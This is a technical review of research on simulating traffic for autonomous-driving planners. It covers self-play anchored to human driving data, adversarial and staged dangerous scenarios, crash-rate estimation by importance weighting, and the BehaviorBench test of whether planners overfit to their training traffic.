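NOMAD's higher success rate does not mean it drives better than the people in the recordings. To compare them, the team converted the human paths into the policy's fixed set of small movements, and rounding errors made some of those paths miss their goals. A car also counts as successful if it gets within 2 m of its goal in time, even if it hit something on the way.

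Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of cars to 0.9%, which accounts for about 70% of the total drop in failures. The share of cars that simply ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%, and failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The parts of the realism score show the same pattern. NOMAD learned Singapore's roads well, and its map compliance rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87. But its score for interaction with other cars barely changed, and its speed, acceleration and turning became less like a human driver's, with that score falling from about 0.51 to 0.42.

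### What the map and the anchor contribute

The change of city explains only part of the rise from 42% to as much as 94%. The Boston anchor reached its goal in only 56% of cases in Boston, so moving to Singapore lowered its success rate by about 14 percentage points. The rest of the gain could have come from self-play improving a weak imitation policy, and self-play might have done that on any map.

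The NOMAD team tested this by running self-play in Boston instead, starting from the same anchor, and evaluating the resulting policy in Singapore. This policy beat plain imitation but reached far fewer goals than NOMAD and was only slightly more realistic than the anchor, so the Singapore map made a real difference. Switching from right-hand to left-hand traffic was only a small part of the problem, since mirroring the Singapore map raised the anchor's success rate only from 42% to 44%. Adapting from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also drives on the right, brought similar gains.

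This result seems to conflict with TerraZero's, in which a self-play policy trained only on US cities was just as realistic in Singapore as one also trained there. One possible reason is that TerraZero's US policy had more varied training, in three cities rather than the one used in the NOMAD experiment. Another is that the anchor penalises departures from Boston driving, which gives the policy less incentive to learn to handle other kinds of road. Nobody has run the two methods on the same maps with the same amount of training, so both explanations are guesses.

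Without the human data, self-play from scratch on the Singapore map reached almost every goal, but its realism levelled off at 0.65–0.70. Strengthening the anchor raised realism and lowered the success rate. The trade-off was mild at the chosen setting, where a 7-point gain in success rate came with a 0.012 drop in realism among the versions the team kept.

The team trained another policy with recordings from Singapore, and it did modestly better than NOMAD. The recordings, 3,200 scenes covering about eight hours of driving, served both as the anchor's examples and as extra starting scenes for self-play. The difference between this policy and NOMAD was much smaller than the difference between NOMAD and plain imitation. But eight hours is little data for imitation learning, so a company with thousands of hours from a city might gain more.

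### Meeting other drivers

Two further experiments changed the traffic around the policy. In the first, the team trained the policy five times from different random starting points and mixed the resulting policies in the same scenes. The mixed groups did no worse than groups of copies from a single run, though they should have if each run had developed its own convention, as in the grid game. At one point in training, for example, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time in both kinds of group.

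The team credits the shared anchor. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include policies trained without an anchor, and those may have mixed just as well. Conventions also had little chance to matter, because a typical test scene had three vehicles on 10 km of lanes.

In the second experiment, the other cars replayed their recorded movements. NOMAD reached fewer goals than it did when driving among copies of itself, but still many more than the Boston anchor did. The team suggests that some of NOMAD's merges relied on the other car making room. OpenGigaflow, which uses no human data, also did worse with log replay, so an anchor does not seem to remove this dependence. NOMAD's realism rose in the same test. The team attributes this to the sensible response to a human driver's movements often being what another human would do.

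### Unrealistic starting scenes

NOMAD measured how realistic its invented starting scenes were by training a classifier to tell them from the recorded test scenes. The classifier used nine facts about each scene, such as the number of vehicles, their speeds and the distance between neighbours.

The classifier scored an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.993, so it could tell generated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. AUC is the probability that the classifier, given one scene of each kind, ranks the generated one as more likely to be generated. Guessing gives 0.5. As a check, the classifier scored 0.501 when it had to tell one set of recorded Singapore scenes from another.

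| Typical (median) starting scene | Generated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 4 | 3 |
| Share of vehicles moving | 100% | 50% |
| Distance to nearest vehicle | 124 m | 27 m |
| Distance to goal | 42 m | 45 m |

The generator scatters cars across the map, mostly in motion, whereas real cars wait in queues and at traffic lights. The training still transferred, which is good evidence that a policy can learn the shape of a city's roads without realistic starting scenes, because it can practise this almost anywhere on the map.

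The evidence is weaker for behaviour towards other drivers. A car that starts 124 m from its nearest neighbour and drives for nine seconds will often not encounter another car. The sparse test scenes rarely required the skills that would depend most on realistic starting scenes, such as joining a queue or merging into dense traffic. The classifier was given only the initial setup of each scene, including where the cars were headed, so its result doesn't measure how they drove afterwards.

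Moderate errors in the density setting left success and realism almost unchanged, while large errors clearly lowered the success rate. This suggests that a rough density estimate from speed readings might be good enough for light traffic in an OpenStreetMap simulator, but it is unknown whether it would be good enough for a congested street.

The clearest failures came from things the map left out. nuPlan's map does not mark kerbside parking, so the generator never lined up parked cars along a street. In test scenes with many parked cars, NOMAD drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Cars that started in unmapped car parks sometimes got lost. The team also warns that a map does not record local customs. NOMAD could not have learned Pittsburgh's habits at left turns, for instance, from the shape of the city's junctions. The team adds that the realism score reflects horns and courtesy gestures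 only as far as they change how cars move. The simulator moves cars directly from one position to the next, without modelling tyres or engines. The team does not claim that the policy is ready for real roads.

### SPACeR: a stronger anchor

*SPACeR*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and the company Applied Intuition, replaces the simple imitation policy with a much better model of human driving. Its anchor is SMART, fine-tuned with CAT-K and trained on the full Waymo dataset. SMART's input covers every road user in the scene, whereas the self-play policy's input covers only what is within 50 m of its car. The policy and the anchor choose from the same 200 motion tokens, so their probabilities are directly comparable. After training, the policy runs without the anchor.

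SPACeR uses the KL penalty in the other direction, as a sum of terms q ln(q/p). If people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that always goes left gets a penalty of only 0.69. Under NOMAD's version, the penalty would be infinite because the policy never goes right. SPACeR's penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that the anchor rules out completely.

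SPACeR can also reward each action by ln p, the log of the probability that the anchor gives it. Alone, this works much worse than the KL penalty, because the policy earns the most reward by always choosing the anchor's most probable action. Self-play with a goal reward and this likelihood reward scored 0.69 for realism, while a goal reward and the KL penalty scored 0.73. Replacing the goal reward with penalties for crashing and leaving the road raised the score to 0.74. The goal reward encourages cars to speed up unnaturally, and a policy with a good anchor doesn't need it.

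The main comparison used Waymo scenes in which the policies controlled all the vehicles. The last column gives the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of 32 simulated ones.

| Policy | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with a simple imitation anchor | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
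| SMART with CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

SPACeR is nearly as realistic as its anchor, but its network is one-fiftieth the size and simulates 212 scenes a second, while the anchor simulates 22.5. It also collides and leaves the road less often than either version of SMART. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scored 0.729, compared with 0.648 for self-play alone.

The anchor does not have to be very good. SPACeR reached 0.732 when anchored to a small version of SMART that scored only 0.636. The anchor seems to work as a rough guide to human habits, and self-play corrects many of its mistakes.

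TerraZero weakens the case these results make for human data. Its vehicles used none, but with varied training scenes and a carefully designed reward, they did just as well on overall realism, scoring 0.740. The two papers apparently used the same version of the test, since both give the same scores for SMART and CAT-K. TerraZero's closest simulated paths were farther from the recordings, though, at 6.1 m, so the anchor may help a policy choose more human speeds and routes.

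SPACeR also used its policy as traffic for testing other planners. It compared the planners' scores in this traffic with their scores in log replay. The two sets of scores agreed less than when CAT-K supplied the traffic, and SPACeR interprets this as a sign that its cars react more. That may be right, but traffic that behaved strangely would also lower the agreement, so the result does not establish that SPACeR gives more accurate planner scores.

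### How much human driving is enough

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* returns to a simple anchor and examines how much human driving it needs. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's earlier simulator, 140 million training steps took five days. With a faster one, their new team ran 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single consumer GPU.

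The reward is +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The anchors imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by the human drivers of Waymo's recording cars. The researchers left out other drivers because the sensors captured their movements less accurately. The policy also controlled pedestrians and cyclists during training. The researchers argue that SPACeR's main experiment makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the anchor, because its pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements.

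They tested each policy on 10,000 new Waymo scenes, where it drove one car and everyone else replayed the recording:

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
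| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring self-play to 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving. The last column is unfair to SMART because SMART does not receive a destination. The 30-minute anchor by itself reached its goal cleanly in only 37% of scenes, so the policy could not have learned to drive from it.

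Anchoring also made the collisions milder. Without an anchor, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% with an anchor. Serious injury becomes much more likely at that level. Over the 10,000 scenes, severe crashes fell from roughly 50 to one.

However, the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate was no higher. A planner's developer would probably accept that trade if the wheels only brushed a kerb, but the researchers do not report how serious the off-road events were.

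Much of the improvement came from slowing down. PPO discounts later rewards, here by 1% for every tenth of a second. A goal reached after 3.8 seconds, the average for self-play alone, is worth 0.68 points, and one reached after 6.4 seconds, the average with the anchor, is worth 0.53. Nothing in the reward discourages speeding, so the policy trained by self-play alone drives fast. In the researchers' videos, the anchored cars also follow at a greater distance, yield at junctions and avoid cutting in.

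An anchor can stop a car from rushing, but a speed limit or a comfort term in the reward might have done the same. The experiment compared anchored self-play only with unanchored self-play using this very simple reward, not with a system like GIGAFLOW, whose developers tuned the reward by hand. It therefore shows that half an hour of recordings can replace some of that tuning, but not that anchoring produces a better driver than tuning does.

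The benefit was also less consistent when the other cars could react. The researchers picked the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths and ran them with both log replay and IDM traffic. With log replay, the 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. With IDM traffic, it cut them from 3.8% to 2.8%, while a three-hour anchor cut them only to 3.6%. Neither test included human drivers reacting in real time, and the researchers say it remains an open question how far these results carry over to real roads.

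### Many maps, few recordings

Another result from the same study matters more for simulators built from public maps. When the researchers kept the 30-minute anchor and increased the number of self-play scenes from 10 to 50,000, the share of tests in which the policy caused a collision fell from 14% to 0.7%. Self-play without an anchor improved almost as much over the same range, so having many scenes to practise in mattered far more than having human data.

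OpenStreetMap has plenty of places to practise. Together, the experiments suggest that a planner could be trained for a town without recordings by converting the town's map, scattering cars over it, and anchoring self-play to a short recording from somewhere else. This is an inference, because no experiment tested the whole method. The 50,000 scenes came with recorded starting positions and goals as well as surveyed lanes. NOMAD generated its starting positions, but it also used surveyed lanes, and its anchor used about eight hours of driving.

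The lanes are the riskiest substitution. NOMAD's biggest gain was in staying on the road, but it trained and tested its policy on the same map of one Singapore district, so any error in the lanes would have affected training and testing equally. A policy trained on converted lanes would face different lanes on the street. Researchers could measure the effect by repeating NOMAD's self-play on OpenStreetMap's map of the district and testing the resulting policy on nuPlan's map.

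## The case for training and testing on rare, dangerous scenarios

Drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). A simulator that reproduced US traffic perfectly would therefore produce about one crash every 530,000 miles. Some researchers conclude that planners learn little from ordinary traffic, however realistic, and that testing in it reveals little about them. They want simulators to produce the rare events in which planners fail.

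Self-play does not necessarily produce rare, dangerous events. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* that copies of one policy share the same goal and learn to cooperate, so their traffic becomes less eventful as they improve.

Planners also need testing on routine driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A planner that handles every staged emergency could still crash in routine traffic, so the paper's tests cover everyday manoeuvres as well as dangerous ones.

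### Roads, drivers and events

A simulator can vary its road layouts, its drivers' styles, or the events that interrupt normal driving. OpenStreetMap supplies many road layouts. Driving styles are also easy to vary, since GIGAFLOW produces a range of them by randomizing reward weights. Events include a car running a red light, a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans, and a wreck blocking the lane.

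Adding one kind of variety to a simulator does not guarantee the others. If every simulated driver is attentive, converting more towns from map data will not produce one who changes lanes without looking. More aggressive drivers may cut in more often, but they will not add construction sites. Developers have to design these events, as TerraZero's developers did with scripted road users, or use software to find them.

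### Staging a dangerous event

Hallgarten and colleagues altered recorded scenes for InterPlan because recordings contain too few rare events and scenes invented from scratch may be unrealistic.

Altered scenes can show which abilities a planner lacks. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that, unlike PDM-Closed, can change lanes and relax some driving rules when stuck. The planner nearly doubled the previous best rule-based score on InterPlan. It scored 74 when combined with a language model, while PDM-Closed scored 42.

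A scripted event can fail to happen once the planner starts reacting. If the ego vehicle reaches a junction two seconds late, the oncoming car meant to test its left turn has already passed. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a controller that tracks the ego vehicle and adjusts the other cars as the scene unfolds. It can change a car's speed or route, or give the dangerous role to a different car.

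Rong and colleagues compared the controller with other methods in CARLA on six kinds of event, including cut-ins and red-light running. They split each event into three stages, tuned every method on one IDM driver, and then tested it on a more assertive driver and a more cautious one. Conventional scripts completed 1.7 of the three stages on average, while the controller completed all three. They also record separately whether the event happened and how the planner responded, because otherwise a planner could pass a cut-in test by driving so slowly that nobody cuts in.

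### Training traffic to cause crashes

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial agent, a simulated road user that earns reward for making the planner fail, instead of scripting its attack. *WorldOcc* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one in a simulator built from recordings in the nuScenes driving dataset. The simulator represents a street as a three-dimensional grid of cells, each labelled with what fills it. The adversary gains reward for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle, and loses reward for driving out of sensing range or getting blocked.

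The benchmark tests each planner in three kinds of traffic. The first is log replay. In the second, a policy trained to imitate the recorded movements drives some of the other cars, and in the third, the adversary drives them. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed.

| What drives the ego vehicle | Recorded traffic | Imitated traffic | Adversarial traffic |
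|---|---|---|---|
| Reference that follows the human path | 0.864 | 0.804 | 0.753 |
| WorldEngine, fine-tuned | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.263 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.228 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.065 |
| Go-Straight | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.221 |

Even the reference loses 0.11 points as the traffic becomes more varied and hostile. But it only replays the recorded path, so it cannot brake for a car that cuts in. Its score measures how often the new traffic enters the space where the human drove, not how well a person would have handled that traffic. The drop from 0.864 to 0.804 may also come partly from errors in the imitation, since those cars were not set up to cause conflicts.

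The learned planners' scores mostly fell less, but they had little room to fall because these planners completed at most a third of their routes even in recorded traffic. Ego-MLP, which does not perceive its surroundings, lost almost three-quarters of its score when the adversary took over. Its lack of perception alone does not explain the drop, because Go-Straight also ignores its surroundings and its score hardly changed.

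Adversarial scenes may be more useful for training when they target a particular planner's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares scenes optimised against each planner with untargeted ones. Training with untargeted scenes lowered SparseDrive's collision rate to 19.1% but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8%, no better than before. Training with targeted scenes gave both planners their best scores and lowest collision rates, and largely preserved their normal driving.

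### Attacks that no driver could avoid

An adversary rewarded for crashes may learn to cause crashes that nobody could avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains why such crashes are bad for training with reinforcement learning. If braking, swerving and accelerating all end in the same crash and the same penalty, the penalty doesn't indicate which action was best. The policy may learn only to drive timidly everywhere.

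Timid driving can also be dangerous. Liu and colleagues warn that a car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may get hit from behind. Such a crash would not lower the planner's nuPlan score.

Asymmetric self-play tries to avoid impossible attacks by making the attacker prove that a solution exists. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues train two policies together, a teacher that creates dangerous scenes and a student that learns to survive them. From each starting position, they run the scene twice. In one run, the teacher drives a few adversarial cars and the student drives the rest. In the other, the teacher drives everyone. The adversarial cars repeat the same actions in both runs, so the teacher cannot go easy on itself. Its reward is:

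teacher reward = student's collisions − teacher's collisions + realism

The first two terms add up to 1 if the student crashes once and the teacher avoids crashing, and to 0 if both crash once. The realism term favours movements close to recorded driving. As the student improves, the teacher has to find harder problems that it can still solve itself.

The researchers trained policies on recorded highway driving, using detailed maps. They then tested the policies on ordinary highway scenes and more than 100 hand-designed emergencies.

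| Training method | Collisions in emergencies | Collisions in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.4% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial scenes | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Teacher and student | 8.2% | 0.0% |

A further experiment supports the objection to impossible attacks. When the researchers stopped penalising the teacher for its own crashes, the student's collision rate in emergencies fell from 8.8% to 2.1%, but its rate in ordinary scenes rose from zero to 1.8%. The student had become overcautious and made extreme evasive manoeuvres for no reason. It would still have ranked first on a benchmark made up only of emergencies.

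Training on solvable attacks can also make a planner too cautious. The researchers used the teacher's scenes to train two complete driving systems that take laser scans as input. After this training, neither crashed in the emergencies. But on ordinary highways, one covered only 62% of the distance an expert planner did, compared with 95% when it had trained on ordinary highway scenes. The other matched the expert's distance.

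### Where to set the limit

Researchers disagree about what makes an attack avoidable. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges this by the laws of motion. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when a car at 5 m/s cuts in and brakes fully, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 15² / (2 × 8), or about 14.1 m, to stop, and the other car needs 1.6 m. If the gap between them is less than the difference, 12.5 m, braking alone cannot prevent a crash, though swerving might. ScenePilot's feasibility score accounts for both braking and swerving, and training steers the attacker towards scenes that are physically avoidable but still defeat the planner.

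In CARLA, this raised the planners' collision rate by 6.2 percentage points while keeping impossible scenes rare. Fine-tuning the planners on these scenes then reduced their crashes.

Other limits depend on what a particular driver can handle. Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert to steer their attack generator towards scenes that a driver can resolve, then choose scenes to suit the learner's current ability. On Waymo scenes, this reduced the training needed by up to 40.6% and lowered collisions in both normal and hostile traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to estimate the "largest feasible region", the set of situations from which a crash is still avoidable. Ruan and colleagues object that earlier work tied this region to a particular controller. A limit tied to one controller can exclude scenes that a better planner would survive, and those scenes expose the current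 planner's weaknesses.

A purely physical limit can classify a crash as avoidable when it isn't, because it assumes an instant reaction and perfect braking. ScenePilot's formula also has no term for road width, so a swerve onto the pavement could count as an escape. A stricter check would need accurate lane edges, because if a road converted from OpenStreetMap had lanes 1 m too wide, an escape could pass the check without fitting on the real street. Implausible attacks can also pass the physical test, such as a car repeatedly swerving at the ego vehicle from a safe distance, which few drivers would do.

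A limit can also be too strict if it considers only the moment the attack begins. By then, a crash with a car cutting in may be unavoidable because the ego vehicle has spent ten seconds in the other driver's blind spot. Liu and colleagues count staying out of such positions as part of safe driving. If a simulator discards every scene in which the crash was unavoidable once the attack began, the planner cannot learn from the earlier mistake.

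### Going back to before the mistake

*CounterPlay* tries to find that earlier moment. It continues the training of a reward-conditioned self-play policy on Waymo scenes in four stages:

1. **Go back.** The simulator saves its state every half second. After a crash, an off-road event or a timeout, the software checks how much future reward the policy expected at each saved state. If this estimate peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 by the failure, the software returns to the last state where it was at least 0.5.
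2. **Retry.** The same policy drives on from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react.
3. **Check.** A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal safely and causes no new or earlier crash or off-road event for anyone else. The best retry must then succeed again with fresh random choices.
4. **Learn.** Training moves the policy's normal style towards the actions of the successful retry.

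About 41% of searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the second run. The test used 1,000 highly interactive Waymo scenes from BehaviorBench, each with eight kinds of traffic, including IDM, SMART and log replay. The table gives the policy's score out of 100 and its at-fault collision rate for its normal and aggressive driving styles.

| Policy | Normal: score | Normal: collisions | Aggressive: score | Aggressive: collisions |
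|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 58.5 | 3.8% | 69.9 | 4.4% |
| A billion more steps of self-play | 58.7 | 2.2% | 69.5 | 3.1% |
| CounterPlay, same budget | 66.6 | 2.6% | 73.6 | 1.9% |

Telling the original policy to drive aggressively improved its score more than CounterPlay did in the normal style, but it also caused more crashes. CounterPlay made the policy more decisive without the increase in crashes. It needed the change of style during retries to do this, and without that change the normal score reached only 59.8.

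Most of the improvement came from fixing hesitation. The original policy ran out of time in 23% of tests and caused a collision in only 4%. CounterPlay fixed 46% of the timeouts, while more self-play fixed 5%. An adversary that only tries to cause crashes might have missed these failures. The search is limited to five preset styles, and the paper does not measure whether the trained policy leaves other drivers worse off.

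### Estimating a natural crash rate

A simulator full of danger exaggerates how often a planner would crash on real roads. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving less weight to events that the simulator produces too often. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to cut-ins, and Feng, Sun and colleagues extended it to longer drives in traffic. The estimate is:

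crash rate = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

Here n is the number of runs, and c is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight w is the run's probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the simulator.

Suppose a cut-in occurs in 1 of 10,000 natural runs but in 1 of 10 simulated runs. In 10,000 simulated runs, the tester sees 200 crashes, all after cut-ins, for a raw crash rate of 2%. Each run with a cut-in has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/10), or 1/1,000, so the 200 crashes count as 0.2 of a crash. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives a natural crash rate of 1 in 50,000.

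Any error in the assumed natural frequency changes the estimated crash rate by the same factor. If cut-ins really occur in 1 of 2,000 runs, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, or 1 in 10,000. The simulated runs would look the same either way, so running more of them would not reveal the mistake.

The method can also miss crashes in ordinary traffic. About 9,000 of the runs had no cut-in, and none crashed. That result is still compatible with a crash rate in ordinary traffic as high as about 1 in 3,000, far above the estimate of 1 in 50,000. A single crash in those runs would have had a weight of 1.11 and raised the estimate more than sixfold. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance weighting may be inaccurate when the number of tests is strictly limited.

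Long drives in traffic create another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for every decision by every other car. If the simulator alters all those decisions, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by altering only a few manoeuvres at critical moments. Every other decision keeps its natural probability and so contributes a ratio of 1.

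In the 2023 work, a neural network learns when another car should attack and with what probability. Over 99% of the moments in the training data were irrelevant to this choice, so the researchers removed them. They call this method dense reinforcement learning.

They tested it on a simulated two-lane highway in runs of 400 m. In natural traffic, modelled on recorded driving, the test vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. In the hostile traffic, it crashed about once in 310 runs, and weighting the results brought the estimated crash rate back in line with the natural one. Estimating the rate to the chosen precision took 91,000 runs on average instead of 190 million. They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, and got a usable estimate after 156 runs on one and 117 on the other.

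Feng, Sun and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that they agree on average with those from their simulated natural traffic. Weighting cannot correct errors in that traffic. The accuracy of the crash rates in *TeraSim* (2025) likewise depends on how well its traffic represents real driving.

Researchers can check simulated traffic against crash records. For one roundabout, *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km in simulation and 1.21 in reality. Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjust these error rates until the mix of crashes matches real statistics.

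*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied its tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. Autoware passed 6 of 14 basic competency tests and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. Moderate errors in the assumed frequencies would not change the conclusion that Autoware is far less safe than a human driver, but they would matter much more for a planner that is close to human safety.

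TeraSim-World takes its rates of dangerous behaviour from crash statistics, but these may not be enough to predict how often a planner would crash. A town mapped only in OpenStreetMap might have police crash records but no count of cut-ins. Suppose human drivers there crash after a cut-in once in 10 million runs. That rate would result if cut-ins occurred in 1 of 10,000 runs and drivers crashed after 1 in 1,000 of them, or if cut-ins occurred in 1 of 2,000 runs and drivers crashed after 1 in 5,000. A planner that crashes after a fifth of cut-ins would crash once in 50,000 runs in the first case and once in 10,000 in the second. Telling the cases apart would require counting cut-ins on the town's real streets, for instance with roadside cameras.

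## Whether planners overfit to the traffic they train against

Learned traffic, self-play, anchored self-play and staged danger each train a planner among vehicles that behave differently. A planner has overfitted to its training traffic if it drives well in that traffic but badly in other kinds. To detect this, researchers have to train the planner in one kind of traffic and test it in several others.

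In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues released BehaviorBench, a benchmark for testing whether planners overfit to the traffic they train against. They conclude that policies trained purely by self-play do overfit to their training opponents.

### How BehaviorBench works

The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 recorded Waymo scenes, with Waymo's lane-level maps. One set is random, and the other contains the scenes with the highest interactivity scores. The score rises with the number of road users whose paths cross the recorded driver's, the time spent within three seconds of a collision, and the amount of braking and steering close to other cars. It is halved if the driver's goal requires neither a turn nor a lane change.

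In each scene the planner drives one car towards the place the recorded driver reached, and has about nine seconds to get there. A traffic model drives the other vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths. Vehicles disappear once they reach their goals. The simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs.

A drive scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise:

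score = 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Alignment is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, and centring falls to zero if the car averages 2 m or more from the centre line. A successful drive with comfort of 0.25, alignment of 0.77 and centring of 0.63 scores 0.62, or 62 on the usual 100-point scale. Those values are typical for the self-play planner, so it would score only a little over 60 even if it succeeded in every scene.

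The eight kinds of traffic are IDM, SMART, log replay, plain self-play and four versions of reward-conditioned self-play. The plain self-play policy has a simple reward for reaching goals without crashing or leaving the road. The reward-conditioned policy has a richer reward with adjustable weights, which the researchers set to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, plus a mixture of all three. The aggressive drivers have a tenth of the normal collision weight. The cautious drivers lose reward for exceeding 10 m/s or coming within eight seconds of hitting the car ahead.

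The table gives the results on the interactive set. The self-play planner is the plain policy, so the traffic in the first row is controlled by the same kind of policy. The planner's scores are averages over three training runs.

| Traffic | Realism of traffic | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed | IDM planner | SMART planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.64 | 59.5 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 33.8 |
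| SMART | 0.74 | 47.2 | 30.4 | 15.7 | 36.8 |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 46.5 | 20.8 | 11.2 | 23.7 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 45.1 | 24.1 | 15.1 | 28.1 |
| Normal | 0.69 | 42.6 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 18.8 |
| Mixture of styles | 0.68 | 42.6 | 12.7 | 7.8 | 14.9 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 40.1 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Log replay | 0.80 | 37.1 | 20.7 | 12.2 | 38.3 |

The realism column uses the 2024 version of the WOSAC score. Plain self-play traffic is the least realistic of the eight, slightly below IDM. The scores for IDM and the conditioned drivers may be slightly too low, because these cars seem to have driven the same way in all 32 simulations of each scene, and WOSAC penalises a lack of variety.

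### Harder traffic or overfitting

The self-play planner scores highest in self-play traffic. Its score is 24% lower with IDM traffic and 38% lower with log replay. But some traffic is harder for every planner. PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules and was never trained in any traffic, also scores 18% and 29% lower. Overfitting might therefore account for only the remaining 6 and 9 percentage points.

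Even this depends on the planner chosen for comparison. The planner that follows the IDM formula loses 27% and 41%, slightly more than the self-play planner. Plain self-play traffic may just be easy to drive in. Its cars are good at reaching their goals, and each car disappears when it reaches its goal, leaving more room for the rest.

The other rows are no more consistent. In SMART traffic, PDM-Closed scores 4% higher than in self-play traffic while the self-play planner scores 21% lower, which looks like overfitting. Among the conditioned drivers, however, the self-play planner's score falls by 22% to 32% and PDM-Closed's by 29% to 71%. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so it gets stuck behind slow, cautious cars. Its low scores there come from this limitation and would hide any overfitting in the self-play planner.

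The score also drops to zero for either a crash or a delay. In the run that Distelzweig and colleagues break down, the self-play planner reached its goal in 96.9% of scenes among copies of itself and in 80.2% among IDM cars. Collisions it caused account for only 3.5 points of the 16.7-point difference. In most of the other failed scenes, it ran out of time or another car hit it. Slow traffic can delay any planner, so collisions are better evidence of habits that work only among copies.

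### Evidence from collisions

The next table gives the share of interactive scenes in which the planner caused a collision. BehaviorBench mostly follows nuPlan's rules on fault, but a planner is also at fault if a car hits it from behind while the planner is changing lanes.

| Traffic | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed | IDM planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
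| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Mixture of styles | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

The SMART row is the clearest sign of overfitting. The two rule-based planners collide about as often in SMART traffic as in self-play traffic, so SMART cars are not much harder to avoid. But the self-play planner collides nine times as often in SMART traffic as in self-play traffic. That ratio is imprecise because the planner's 0.5% collision rate in self-play traffic is only five collisions in 1,000 scenes, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from five to 46.

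The merge described earlier suggests how this could happen. A self-play neighbour can make room early for a car drifting towards its lane, because it has learned that a crash would reduce its reward too. A planner that has learned to expect this may start a merge beside an IDM car or a replayed car, which doesn't make room early, and the gap may be closed. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the over-reliance on other drivers' cooperation that Sisask and colleagues saw in their self-play policies.

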